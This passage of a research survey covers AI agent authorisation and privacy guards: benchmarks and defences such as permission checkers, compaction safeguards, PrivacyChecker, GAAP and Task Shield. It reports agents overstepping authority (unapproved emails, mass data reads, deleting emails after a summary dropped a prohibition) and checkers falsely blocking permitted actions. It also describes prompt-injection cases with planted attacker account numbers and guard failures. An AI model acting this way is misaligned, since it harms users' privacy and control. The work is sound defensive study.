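In a second test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian put an authorised and an unauthorised request in the same email. In each of the 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards a message from an outside contact and asks the agent to do two things. The user has delegated the first, an internal job such as opening a ticket, but hasn't approved the second, a reply to the outsider such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. The agent wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios with GPT-5.2, 34% with GPT-5.4 and 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

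When the user's instructions also said that external communication needed the user's approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The agents had evidently treated permission for one request as permission for everything in the thread.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) measured how such a statement affects a guard. The study examined Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, three products in which a language model approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. It ran each product on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and on 244 AgentDojo cases. The operations tasks come with an answer key listing the objects the agent may change. By that key, the agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions and 217 authorised ones.

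The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised ones. None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions more often than authorised ones by a statistically significant margin.

The miss rates measure missing information at least as much as bad reasoning. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say that, and the checker approved deleting someone else's. A cautious colleague might have asked first.

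Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers without executing them, changing one condition at a time. In the main comparison, they added a sentence to the request that limited its scope, for example by allowing the agent to delete only files in the development area that belong to a named user and component. A miss in this table is an out-of-scope action that the checker approved.

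| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the rates above because the checkers judged the same actions again and some verdicts changed. Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a guard stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. The drop in Codex's false blocks is the only change in the table that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.057).

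A stronger model did not have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more when they used one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage of checking and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks on the AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Adding more information about the objects did not help by itself either. When the researchers ran the same procedure with nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 59% after they added tool outputs and details such as each object's owner. Once they stated the scope, the same additions cut the miss rate from 9% to 1%. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, so a checker applying the rule "only your own jobs" needs an earlier output to determine whose job it is. Similarly, the rule "pay only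 Alice" is of little use to a guard that has an account number but no record of where it came from.

Some errors occurred even when the checker recognised the limits of what the user had authorised. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

The agents also did better when the scope was stated. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 operations tasks on each product this way, no agent proposed an action labelled out of scope, which matches the fall to 0.0% that Qu and colleagues found for Claude Code. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

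These results come from perfect instructions, however. The researchers derived each statement from the answer key, so it contained exactly the rules the test applied, and they chose a benchmark that deliberately leaves scope ambiguous. Users who write their own rules will forget some. Simply naming the target in the original request may provide part of the benefit. At most 3% of requests that did so led to an out-of-scope proposal, compared with 31–75% of the broadest requests.

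### Overstepping when a permitted route exists

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents exceed their authority even when they could finish the job without doing so. Each of the benchmark's 648 tasks has a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the user's authorisation, without any attacker or planted instruction. In one example, the user asks for a follow-up email to a contact whose details the agent already has. The agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox, because the extra material would improve the draft.

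The benchmark sorts violations into four types: reading data beyond the boundary, using tools that the task doesn't permit, widening the task, and carrying on after it should have ended. Among 13 models, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43–61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, succeeded in 92.3% and overstepped in 57.1%. The violations were mostly avoidable, since for 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one model succeeded at least once without overstepping. They also tended to recur, as each of the three worst models overstepped in about 85% of attempts at the tasks where it overstepped at all.

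The weakest models overstepped least, but their low rates mean little because they also completed few tasks. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 2.9% of runs and completed only 26.9% of the tasks. A design that separates planning from execution also reduced both violations and task success. It cut one Qwen model's violations from 61% to 8% of runs, but the success rate among its compliant runs fell from 94% to 23%.

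These figures are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because every task contains a temptation to overstep and the researchers kept only tasks in which trial agents had done so. The labels are also imperfect. A person audited 20 tasks and found that the permitted route was feasible in only 70% of them.

The pattern of violations matters more for guards than the rate. Reading too much data was the most common type for nearly every model, and it tended to happen in the first half of a run, where guards often check least closely. Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo set-up, for instance, allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task. If an agent reads the whole inbox before paying Alice, the reading changes nothing in the outside world, but the agent now has Ben's diagnosis and the attacker's account number in its context.

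### When a summary replaces the conversation

An agent can lose track of what a user has authorised, even when the user stated it clearly. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks which emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. After compaction, when the user tells it to continue, it deletes ten emails.

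*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that summaries in its tests kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Prohibitions seem especially likely to be lost. In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

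Shortening a conversation is harmless if the summary keeps the constraints. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed their boundaries when they had the full conversation or a summary that preserved the constraints, but they did so in 87% of runs when the summary left the constraints out. In the tests in *Lost in Context Compaction*, extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that induces the summariser to drop a legitimate constraint.

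Compaction can corrupt a guard's policy as well as the agent's memory. A guard like Progent derives its policy from the latest user message, and both Claude Code and Codex insert the summary produced by compaction into the conversation as a user message. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, observed this at all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded. The next policy may therefore be based on text the user never wrote. Keeping the first policy for the whole session would avoid this problem, but under a fixed policy agents completed a second, different task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got its own policy.

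In one experiment, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which comes from an attacker, lists a different account number as plain data, with no instruction. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while the policy derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

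Better summaries won't fully solve this. The newest summarising models flagged nearly all injected instructions but rarely flagged a false account number, and Fei and colleagues prove why. Let p_L be the probability that a guard accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. If the guard sees only text, with no evidence of who wrote it, then

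p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are statistically, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. An instruction addressed to the agent looks unlike anything in a normal notice, so the distance is large. If a forged notice reads exactly like a real one, the distance is zero and the guard must accept both equally often.

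The proposed remedy gives the agent and the guard different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the policy-writing model receives every user message, unaltered and in order. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, and if a message is missing or changed, the guard permits no calls. In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs where the agent worked from the summary under this arrangement, no attacker achieved their goal.

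It protects the landlord's account because the user stated the account number. Alice's number was never in the user's messages, so even with a perfect record of them, the guard can't determine which of the two numbers in the inbox is hers.

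## Checking what a tool call discloses

The generated policy for Alice's request allowed the agent to send her any text. To keep the clinic out of the email, something has to check what the message says, who will read it and whether the user would want that person to know. An agent could do this check itself, but tests since 2024 show that most agents do it badly, even when they can recognise private information.

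### Recognising private information and leaking it anyway

PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues published in 2024, tests a model in two ways. In one test, the model answers a direct question about whether sharing an item would be appropriate. In the other, it receives a prewritten record of an agent's earlier steps, which includes private material, and writes the final action, such as an email. The case counts as a leak if that action reveals a sensitive item.

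Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o in *Privacy in Action*. When asked, the model identified private information correctly 98.0% of the time, but it still leaked that information in 33.1% of cases while working on a task, even though its instructions called for "the highest level of discretion". The researchers rarely found any mention of privacy in the model's reasoning in the leaked cases. The model typically decided that all the information was relevant and started drafting.

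PrivacyLens makes the task fairly easy because it gives the agent a prewritten record of the earlier steps. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt 150 cases with working Gmail and Notion tools, the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 17.4% to 26.3%. In one case, failed and repeated tool calls left the agent with a confidential strategy document but not the public presentation it should have used.

### How often current agents leak

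Newer benchmarks score what agents do in working applications or with the full contents of a user's apps. Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents and found an average leak rate of 67.9%. They score each output using ordinary code that looks for the forbidden items and a language model that looks for paraphrases. A leak that only the model reports counts if the text supports it. Two people labelled a tenth of the outputs without seeing the scores, and their labels closely matched the scores (Cohen's kappa 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

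Claude Opus 4.7, the most careful agent in that test, leaked in 9.3% of the scenarios with a vague request. It leaked in 33.3% of those where the forbidden items sat next to the ones the user wanted, as a clinic visit might in the same calendar as the free hours. However, there were only 18 such scenarios.

Those rates come from agents that received the apps' contents as text and wrote one final message. When Opus operated the apps itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. In one run, the user asked it to send Nora a status update from the to-do list. It sent her all twelve items, including ones about the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner.

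Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks across 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. For each scenario, a language model drafts a contract that lists what the agent may share, what it must protect and who must not receive the protected items. An item stays on the protected list only if the model rejects its disclosure from the viewpoints of a person who is strict about privacy, one who is moderate and one who is relaxed. A further check compares the contract with the text of a privacy law or policy. After each run, a judging model compares the agent's outgoing messages with the contract and must identify any leaked value, its destination and the step at which it leaked. The whole task counts as a leak if even one protected item reaches a prohibited recipient.

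| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
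| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | Google ADK | 95.5% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Google ADK | 98.2% | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of these agents complete nearly every task, so competence explains little of the large differences in leakage. The software around the model also changes the leakage rate, by 11 points for Opus 5 and 8 for GPT-6 Astra. As with Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, the absolute rates overstate leakage in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked information and reworded requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that stands on its own.

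On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of US Social Security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. They seem to have learned which facts are usually secret better than which facts are appropriate to share with a given recipient. They leaked protected contents of the calendar more often than those of any other application.

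Even a low leak rate adds up with repeated use. According to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. An agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided leaks in 89.5% of individual tasks but in only 52.9% of whole sequences. This is close to the 51% expected if errors were independent across six tasks (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51).

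### When several people share an agent

When a team shares one assistant, private information can reach the wrong colleague without leaving the organisation. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) presents 265 workplace scenarios about decisions such as assigning work or discharging a patient. Each fact has one label for whether the decision requires it and another for which users may see it. An agent can therefore fail by using a fact that the decision doesn't need or by exposing any fact to the wrong user. In one example, which closely resembles Alice's case, a scheduler may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

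The agents in this test gather facts before they decide, and two judging models check those facts. The main score is the share of inappropriate facts that the agent gathered in at least one of three runs. Because this score counts facts and AgentCIScope's counts tasks, a lower figure on this test than on AgentCIScope doesn't mean an agent is safer.

With one agent that saw every user's data and had strong privacy instructions, the rate was 19.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 40.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. When each user had a separate agent with only that user's data, the average over eight models fell from 36.8% to 19.0%. But the separate agents also missed more of the necessary facts. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 97.0% of them as a single agent and 53.9% as a group. Combining private and shared memory recovered some of the missing facts but raised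 exposure to the wrong users from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions.

Gupta and colleagues also found that agents mostly leak information that looks relevant. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, and 42.9% of facts that looked useful for the decision but weren't. The clinic visit falls in the second category, because Alice does need to know that Thursday morning is taken.

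### Removing data before the agent sees it

AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues published in 2024, limits what an agent can reveal by limiting the data it receives. A language model selects the data that a task requires, and the agent that talks to outsiders receives only that selection. An outsider who manipulates this agent can't extract anything else from it. For Alice's email, the selecting model would read the calendar and pass on the busy and free hours without the reasons, so the agent couldn't reveal the clinic visit.

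This works well when the necessary data is obvious from the request, but it is harder when the agent has to look for it. To find Alice's account number, something has to search the user's mail, which also contains Ben's diagnosis and the attacker's message. If the selecting model does the searching, it may read those too, and so it faces the same problem as the agent.

Gupta and colleagues tested an idealised form of data minimisation. They removed the private details from each necessary fact and attached warnings to the private facts. Violations fell substantially. They point out that this method requires knowing in advance which facts are appropriate to disclose and in what form, which is the judgement that models get wrong.

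### Judging each information flow before release

Wang and colleagues' own method, PrivacyChecker, makes the model raise the privacy question before it acts. A single prompt takes the model through these steps:

1. List every information flow implied by the request, the tool results and the earlier conversation, giving all five parameters for each.
2. Decide whether each flow is appropriate, answering yes or no with a short reason.
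3. Apply written guidelines, if the user or organisation has supplied any.
4. Write the message, leaving out or generalising whatever received a "no".

A correct run on the email to Alice would produce verdicts like these:

| Information for Alice | Subject | Share? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hours next week | The user | Yes | The user asked the agent to tell her |
| Busy on Thursday morning | The user | Yes | She needs it to choose a time |
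| Clinic visit on Thursday morning | The user, as a patient | No | The user has not chosen to tell her |
| "Visit Ben in hospital" | Ben and the user | No | It reveals Ben's health, and Ben has not agreed |

The agent would then give Alice the busy hours without either reason.

The model can go wrong at any step. Wang and colleagues examined the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information while using PrivacyChecker. In 18, it wrongly judged the flow to be appropriate. In 11, it correctly judged the flow to be inappropriate but put the information in the message anyway, and in 3 it failed to list the flow. The other 4 were mostly scoring problems. A separate check of the finished message could catch the 11 leaks that followed a correct judgment, since the model had already identified those flows as inappropriate.

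Writing down the verdicts also helps prevent leaks. When Qwen3-14B judged flows without stating its verdicts, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%. An accurate list of flows helps too. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 8.3% to 4.3% when the researchers gave it a correct list.

A developer can put PrivacyChecker in the agent's system prompt, in the description of the email tool, or in a separate tool that receives the draft and the run so far. Only the separate tool resembles a guard, and only if the harness blocks emails that the tool hasn't approved. With o3 and working tools, all three arrangements cut the leak rate from 26.3% to between 5.3% and 8.7%. The method was less effective when tasks involved a third application. In 36 such cases, the system-prompt version cut the leak rate from 28.6% to 16.7%, and the failures often came from information flows that the model had missed or described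 ambiguously.

A separate guard can make its own mistakes. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which one person shares data with an agent and another asks the agent for it. The guard models sometimes inferred that the agent could pass the data on because nothing had blocked the agent from receiving it. This treats permission for one flow as permission for another. If Ben tells the user his diagnosis, that doesn't mean the agent may tell Alice.

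In these simulations, agents with no defence kept 35.5% of the protected items private, and guards raised this to only 47.0%. When a guard blocks an agent, the agent also receives only an error message, which doesn't help it write a better email. Wen and colleagues had more success with a model that advises the agent after each tool result, before the agent drafts anything. With this advice, agents kept 75.9% of protected items private and shared 86.9% of the items they should have shared, up from 81.2%. After the advising model was trained on earlier failures, agents in new scenarios kept 94.2% of protected items private and shared 80.6% of the appropriate items.

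### Training the model to reason about norms

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) try to teach the agent's model to judge what to disclose. They first prompt the model to identify which details the task needs and which to withhold. They then train it by reinforcement learning on about 700 synthetic examples, rewarding it for completing the task with appropriate information and penalising it for inappropriate disclosures.

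Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports PrivacyLens results for four small open models. For Mistral-7B, the prompt alone reduced the leak rate from 47.9% to 28.8%, but helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 on a three-point scale because the model withheld information the task needed. Training raised helpfulness to 1.84, with a leak rate of 31.1%. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve, with a leak rate of 18.2% originally and 18.5% after training.

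Training has the advantage of adding no separate check when the agent runs. But three of the four trained models still leaked in about a third of cases, and a small specialised model can do worse than a large general one. Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyAlign-Nemotron-4B, another model trained for contextual integrity. It gathered 76.2% of the inappropriate facts, three times the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, and fewer of the necessary facts than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

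### Requiring the user's permission

All of these methods rely on a model's judgement. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, propose GAAP, which assumes that the model may be mistaken or under an attacker's control. The agent can't call tools directly. It writes a plan, which is a short program of tool calls, and ordinary software runs the plan as follows:

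1. It labels each piece of private data with its source, such as a particular file. Anything computed from that data inherits the label.
2. Before each tool call, it works out who would receive the data. For `send_email`, this includes the person the email is addressed to.
3. It looks up each combination of data and recipient in a database of the user's permissions. If there is no entry, it asks the user and normally saves the answer.
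4. It records the disclosure. If an airline later returns a confirmation that may contain the user's passport number, the software can attach the passport label again.

GAAP therefore guarantees that no labelled data goes to anyone without the user's permission, whatever the model does. In tests with seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks, no attack made GAAP disclose data against the user's permissions. Conseca, the policy generator described earlier, let five of the seven kinds succeed on some tasks, as did a language model acting as judge. GAAP doesn't protect private data that the user types into the request. It protects only confidentiality, so it isn't designed to stop a payment to the wrong account.

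The guarantee is of limited use for the email to Alice because the labels record where data came from, not what it contains. If the calendar tool returns the whole week under one label, a list of free hours carries the same label as the clinic visit. In both cases, GAAP would prompt the user to decide whether this calendar data may go to Alice. A user who agrees in order to share the free hours also permits sharing the clinic visit, and a saved answer applies to later emails too. Finer labels would help, as would a counterfactual test of whether the clinic entry influenced the message. The permission also lacks a transmission principle, since it specifies the data and the recipient but not the purpose.

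These checks can also burden the user with questions. Across 100 tasks, GAAP asked an average of 1.5 questions per task, or 3.8 without saved answers, while Conseca asked 0.2. Stanley and colleagues answered most of the questions from permissions set in advance, so the tests don't show how carefully a busy person would read each question.

### Harmless pieces that add up

A check that covers one message at a time can approve two messages that are harmless separately but revealing together. Suppose the agent emails Alice that the user is busy every Thursday morning. In a later email about returning a book, it mentions that the user will be on Mill Road on Thursday morning. If Alice knows that the kidney clinic is on Mill Road, she can infer from the two emails that the user is having treatment there.

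Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, address this in systems where several agents pass information to one another. Their system keeps a record D(v) of what each recipient v has already received. It also has a map of the planned work, which shows where each agent's output will go next. Let P be the set of transfers that an item would go through. The system approves the item for P only if

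CI(d, u, v, a, ρ | D(v)) = 1 for every transfer u → v in P,

where d is the subject, a the type of information and ρ the transmission principle. CI equals 1 if a judging model finds the transfer appropriate, given what v already knows. A single inappropriate transfer therefore makes the whole route unacceptable.

The system can respond to an unacceptable route in two ways. Suppose a scheduling agent needs to know about the clinic visit, and its output goes to another agent that emails Alice. In "full-scope" mode, the system doesn't tell the scheduling agent about the visit, because that information could eventually reach Alice. In "auto-region" mode, the system tells the scheduling agent about the visit, and a filter removes that information from anything sent to the emailing agent.

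Wu and colleagues tested the system on 144 cases with four agents each, one or two of them under an attacker's control. Without protection, each case averaged 15.84 unauthorised disclosures. A check that considered the recipient's history, but only when an item first left memory, reduced this to 10.47, and checking every transfer as it happened reduced it to 6.11. Auto-region mode reduced it to 1.49 and full-scope mode to 0.62. These two modes had their largest advantage over the simpler checks in stopping information from being passed on, so the experiment supports looking ahead along the route more strongly than keeping the record. But looking ahead requires a fixed plan, and many agents decide each step only after seeing the last result.

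The record includes items that a recipient is allowed to receive but may not have received yet. Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming that anything acceptable to tell a person who knows more is also acceptable to tell a person who knows less. This isn't always true. "The results were fine" is harmless to a sister who knows about the medical test, but it reveals the test to one who doesn't. If a guard wrongly treats the test as something she already knows about, it could approve the message.

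### What the recipient can work out

Staab and colleagues' system, also called PrivacyFlow, tries to predict such inferences before the agent acts. One model rates how sensitive the requested data is. A planner then divides the task into steps, notes where each piece of information came from and why it was collected, and describes what each recipient probably already knows. Another model combines the planned disclosures with that knowledge and looks for anything sensitive the recipient could infer. A further check compares all the flows, including the inferred ones, with the norms of the context. Finally, a judge executes the plan, blocks it, sends it back for changes or asks the user.

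In an example from the researchers' pilot study, a manager who was the subject of a confidential audit received a meeting agenda that mentioned "SIV procedure deviations" and "remediation actions". The manager could work out from those phrases that there was an audit, even though the agenda didn't mention it and a search for the word "audit" would have found nothing.

PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53–80% across six models. In a sample of 200 remaining failures, half occurred because the plan included more detail than the task needed, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode. Another 11.5% involved context or inference. For example, "medical hardship" sounds vague, but a hospital the user owes money to can match it to clinical records. Unlike GAAP, PrivacyFlow doesn't enforce its decisions, so the agent carrying out the plan can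 still depart from it.

### Leakage, usefulness and cost

The table compares each method with the unprotected or baseline agent in the same test. Figures in different rows come from different tests or measures, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | Source and model | Leakage | Usefulness | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific privacy prompts | Goel and Gurevych; three models | 37.7% → 12.5–15.4% of scenarios | 63% → 79–86% with everything required | Longer instructions |
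| Separate filter | Goel and Gurevych; the same three models | 37.7% → 10.2% of scenarios | 63% → 22.5% with everything required | One model call per message |
| PrivacyChecker | Wang and colleagues; GPT-4o | 33.1% → 8.3% of cases | Helpfulness 2.69 → 2.45 out of 3 | Extra reasoning |
| PrivacyChecker | Gupta and colleagues; GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% → about 6% of inappropriate facts | 97.0% → 77.9% of necessary facts | Extra reasoning |
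| Training | Microsoft; Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% → 33.9% of cases | Helpfulness 2.37 → 2.30 out of 3 | Training |
| PrivacyFlow | Staab and colleagues; Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1% → 24.9% of task sequences | Average utility 0.97 → 0.94 | 3.9 times the running time, 2.9 times the tokens |
| Full-scope mode | Wu and colleagues; Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as judge | 15.84 → 0.62 disclosures per case | 81.0% → 77.9% of questions correct | About 144,500 judge tokens per run |
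| GAAP | Stanley and colleagues; GPT-5.6 Sol | No disclosure attack succeeded | Task success up to 10% lower | 2.9 times the model cost, 6.7 times the running time, 1.5 questions per task |

Prompts seem to give the most benefit for the least effort, but their wording seems to matter a great deal. One of Goel and Gurevych's prompts made the agent name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing anything. Staab and colleagues instead tried a general instruction to protect privacy, which changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests also differ, since Staab and colleagues' agents had to find information for themselves over several tasks, which gives an instruction more time to lose its effect.

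The separate filter did badly because it lacked the context of the task. It removed 1.3 to 2.0 items per message, including ones the recipient needed. A guard on `send_email` that receives only the draft would have the same problem, so it also needs at least the user's request and the recipient's relationship to the user.

PrivacyChecker seems to make the agent only slightly less useful in Wang and colleagues' test but much less useful in Gupta and colleagues'. This is probably partly because an email in Wang and colleagues' test can omit a necessary fact and still get a good helpfulness score, whereas Gupta and colleagues count every missing fact. Their scenarios also attach private details to necessary facts, so a checker that rejects the whole statement removes both. For example, if the agent left Thursday out of the email to Alice, the clinic would stay private, but she might suggest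 meeting on Thursday morning.

PrivacyFlow sometimes withheld information with no benefit to privacy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 240 tasks succeeded without PrivacyFlow but failed with it. In 201 of them, the agent leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow. Usually the agent still acted but left out an important detail or used the wrong value.

Asking the user for permission can recover some of this loss. When Staab and colleagues counted approved requests for permission as privacy successes, the share of GPT-5.4's task sequences that were both private and reasonably useful rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. But GPT-5.4 asked for permission in 89.4% of tasks, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the user was a language model that accepted nearly every request. A real user who was asked this often might also accept nearly every request, including the one to disclose the clinic visit.

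## Checking that a tool call serves the user's goal

Most injected instructions are unrelated to the user's request, such as an instruction to send a security code to an outsider during a calendar task. A guard can stop such a call by checking whether it helps with the request, without deciding whether it is harmful. The simplest check compares the tool's name with a list, and more elaborate checks use a language model to judge the whole call.

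### Listing the tools a request needs

The tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested with AgentDojo limits the agent to a list of tools chosen in advance. Before the agent reads any emails or files, a language model receives the user's request and the full set of tools and picks the ones the task needs. For the Alice request, these would be the same four tools that the generated policy allowed, so an injected instruction to delete files would fail even if the agent tried to follow it.

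Such lists stop many attacks. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces one through seL4, an operating-system kernel that blocks any call to a function the task has no permission to use. The kernel stopped 233 (65%) of the 358 attacks that had succeeded without the restriction by blocking a function the attack needed.

A model has to predict the tools from the request alone, which can be difficult. It is easy in AgentDojo, where a user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a named file, which requires reading a file and sending money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Its own benchmark has 60 tasks, all of which require this. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. Agents using the tool filter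 or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks.

Weng and colleagues saw a similar loss on tasks whose requests leave out details. In runs without an attack, the tool filter reduced utility from 92.5% to 65.0% and blocked at least one action in a quarter of runs. Alice's agent would get stuck if her email said that her account number was in a shared document, because the list contains no tool for opening documents.

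### Scoring each call against the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, replaced the list with a judgement about each call. Their guard, Task Shield, asks whether a call contributes to something the user asked for. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages. The Alice request contains two: send her 80 euros, and tell her when the user is free next week.
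2. When the agent proposes a call, a model scores it against each of these instructions. An essential step scores 1, an intermediate step or reasonable attempt scores between 0 and 1, and anything else scores 0.
3. The guard adds up the scores. If c(e, t) is the score of call e against user instruction t, the total is C(e) = Σₜ c(e, t).
4. If the total is 0, the guard stops the call. It tells the agent which call was misaligned, explains the risk and repeats the user's instructions, and the agent can then try again.

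Intermediate steps matter because few calls carry out a request directly. If a user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are available would score high. If a user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it would get a medium score, since the search might not find it.

Task Shield also scores the instructions it finds in the agent's messages and in tool results. When an instruction in a tool result serves none of the user's goals, Task Shield leaves the text in place and attaches a warning.

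The model that scores tool calls receives the arguments and gives a 0 if they are inconsistent with the request. Jia and colleagues use the example of an email to Bob when the user asked the agent to write to Alice. For the running example, it might give these scores:

| Proposed call | Send Alice 80 euros | Tell Alice when the user is free | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` for Alice's account number | 0.5 | 0 | Allow |
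| `read_calendar` for next week | 0 | 0.5 | Allow |
| `send_money`, 80 euros to Alice's real account | 1 | 0 | Allow |
| `send_money`, 80 euros to the attacker's account | 1 | 0 | Allow |
| `send_money`, 800 euros to either account | 0 | 0 | Block |
| `send_email` to Alice with the free hours | 0 | 1 | Allow |
| `send_email` to Alice with the free hours and the clinic visit | 0 | 1 | Allow |
| `send_email` to a stranger | 0 | 0 | Block |

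Task Shield improves on the tool list by stopping the payment of 800 euros and the email to a stranger. It would probably still allow both harmful calls in the running example. The scoring model's prompt includes a warning that information from tools may be untrustworthy, but both account numbers come from emails, so the warning applies equally to each. The check on tool results looks for instructions, so it can miss a false account number that appears as plain data.

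The threshold is also lenient, since any score above zero against any one instruction is enough. The sample answer in one of the paper's prompts gives 0.5 to an instruction it describes as "unnecessary or unrelated to achieving the primary task", and that instruction would pass with a threshold of zero.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with OpenAI models from 2024. These are the results for GPT-4o under the strongest of three static attacks:

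| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.8% | 56.3% | 72.2% |
| Task Shield | 2.1% | 69.8% | 73.2% |

Task Shield clearly did better than the tool filter here, especially at letting the agent finish its task during an attack. But nine of the 13 attacks that got past it were in the banking environment, where the user's tasks and the attacker's goals both often involve payments. The researchers ran each case once, on a single benchmark, and concede that an adaptive attack might succeed because Task Shield relies on a language model.

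*AgentSentry* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, later reported less favourable results: Task Shield lowered attack success rates but also made the agent complete fewer tasks. Task Shield did worse against an attack that names the tools the agent should call.

### Looking for a change of goal

Meta released AlignmentCheck in April 2025 as part of its open-source LlamaFirewall. AlignmentCheck examines the agent's whole run as well as the latest tool call. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, a language model, given a few worked examples, compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective and looks for signs that the agent has changed its goal.

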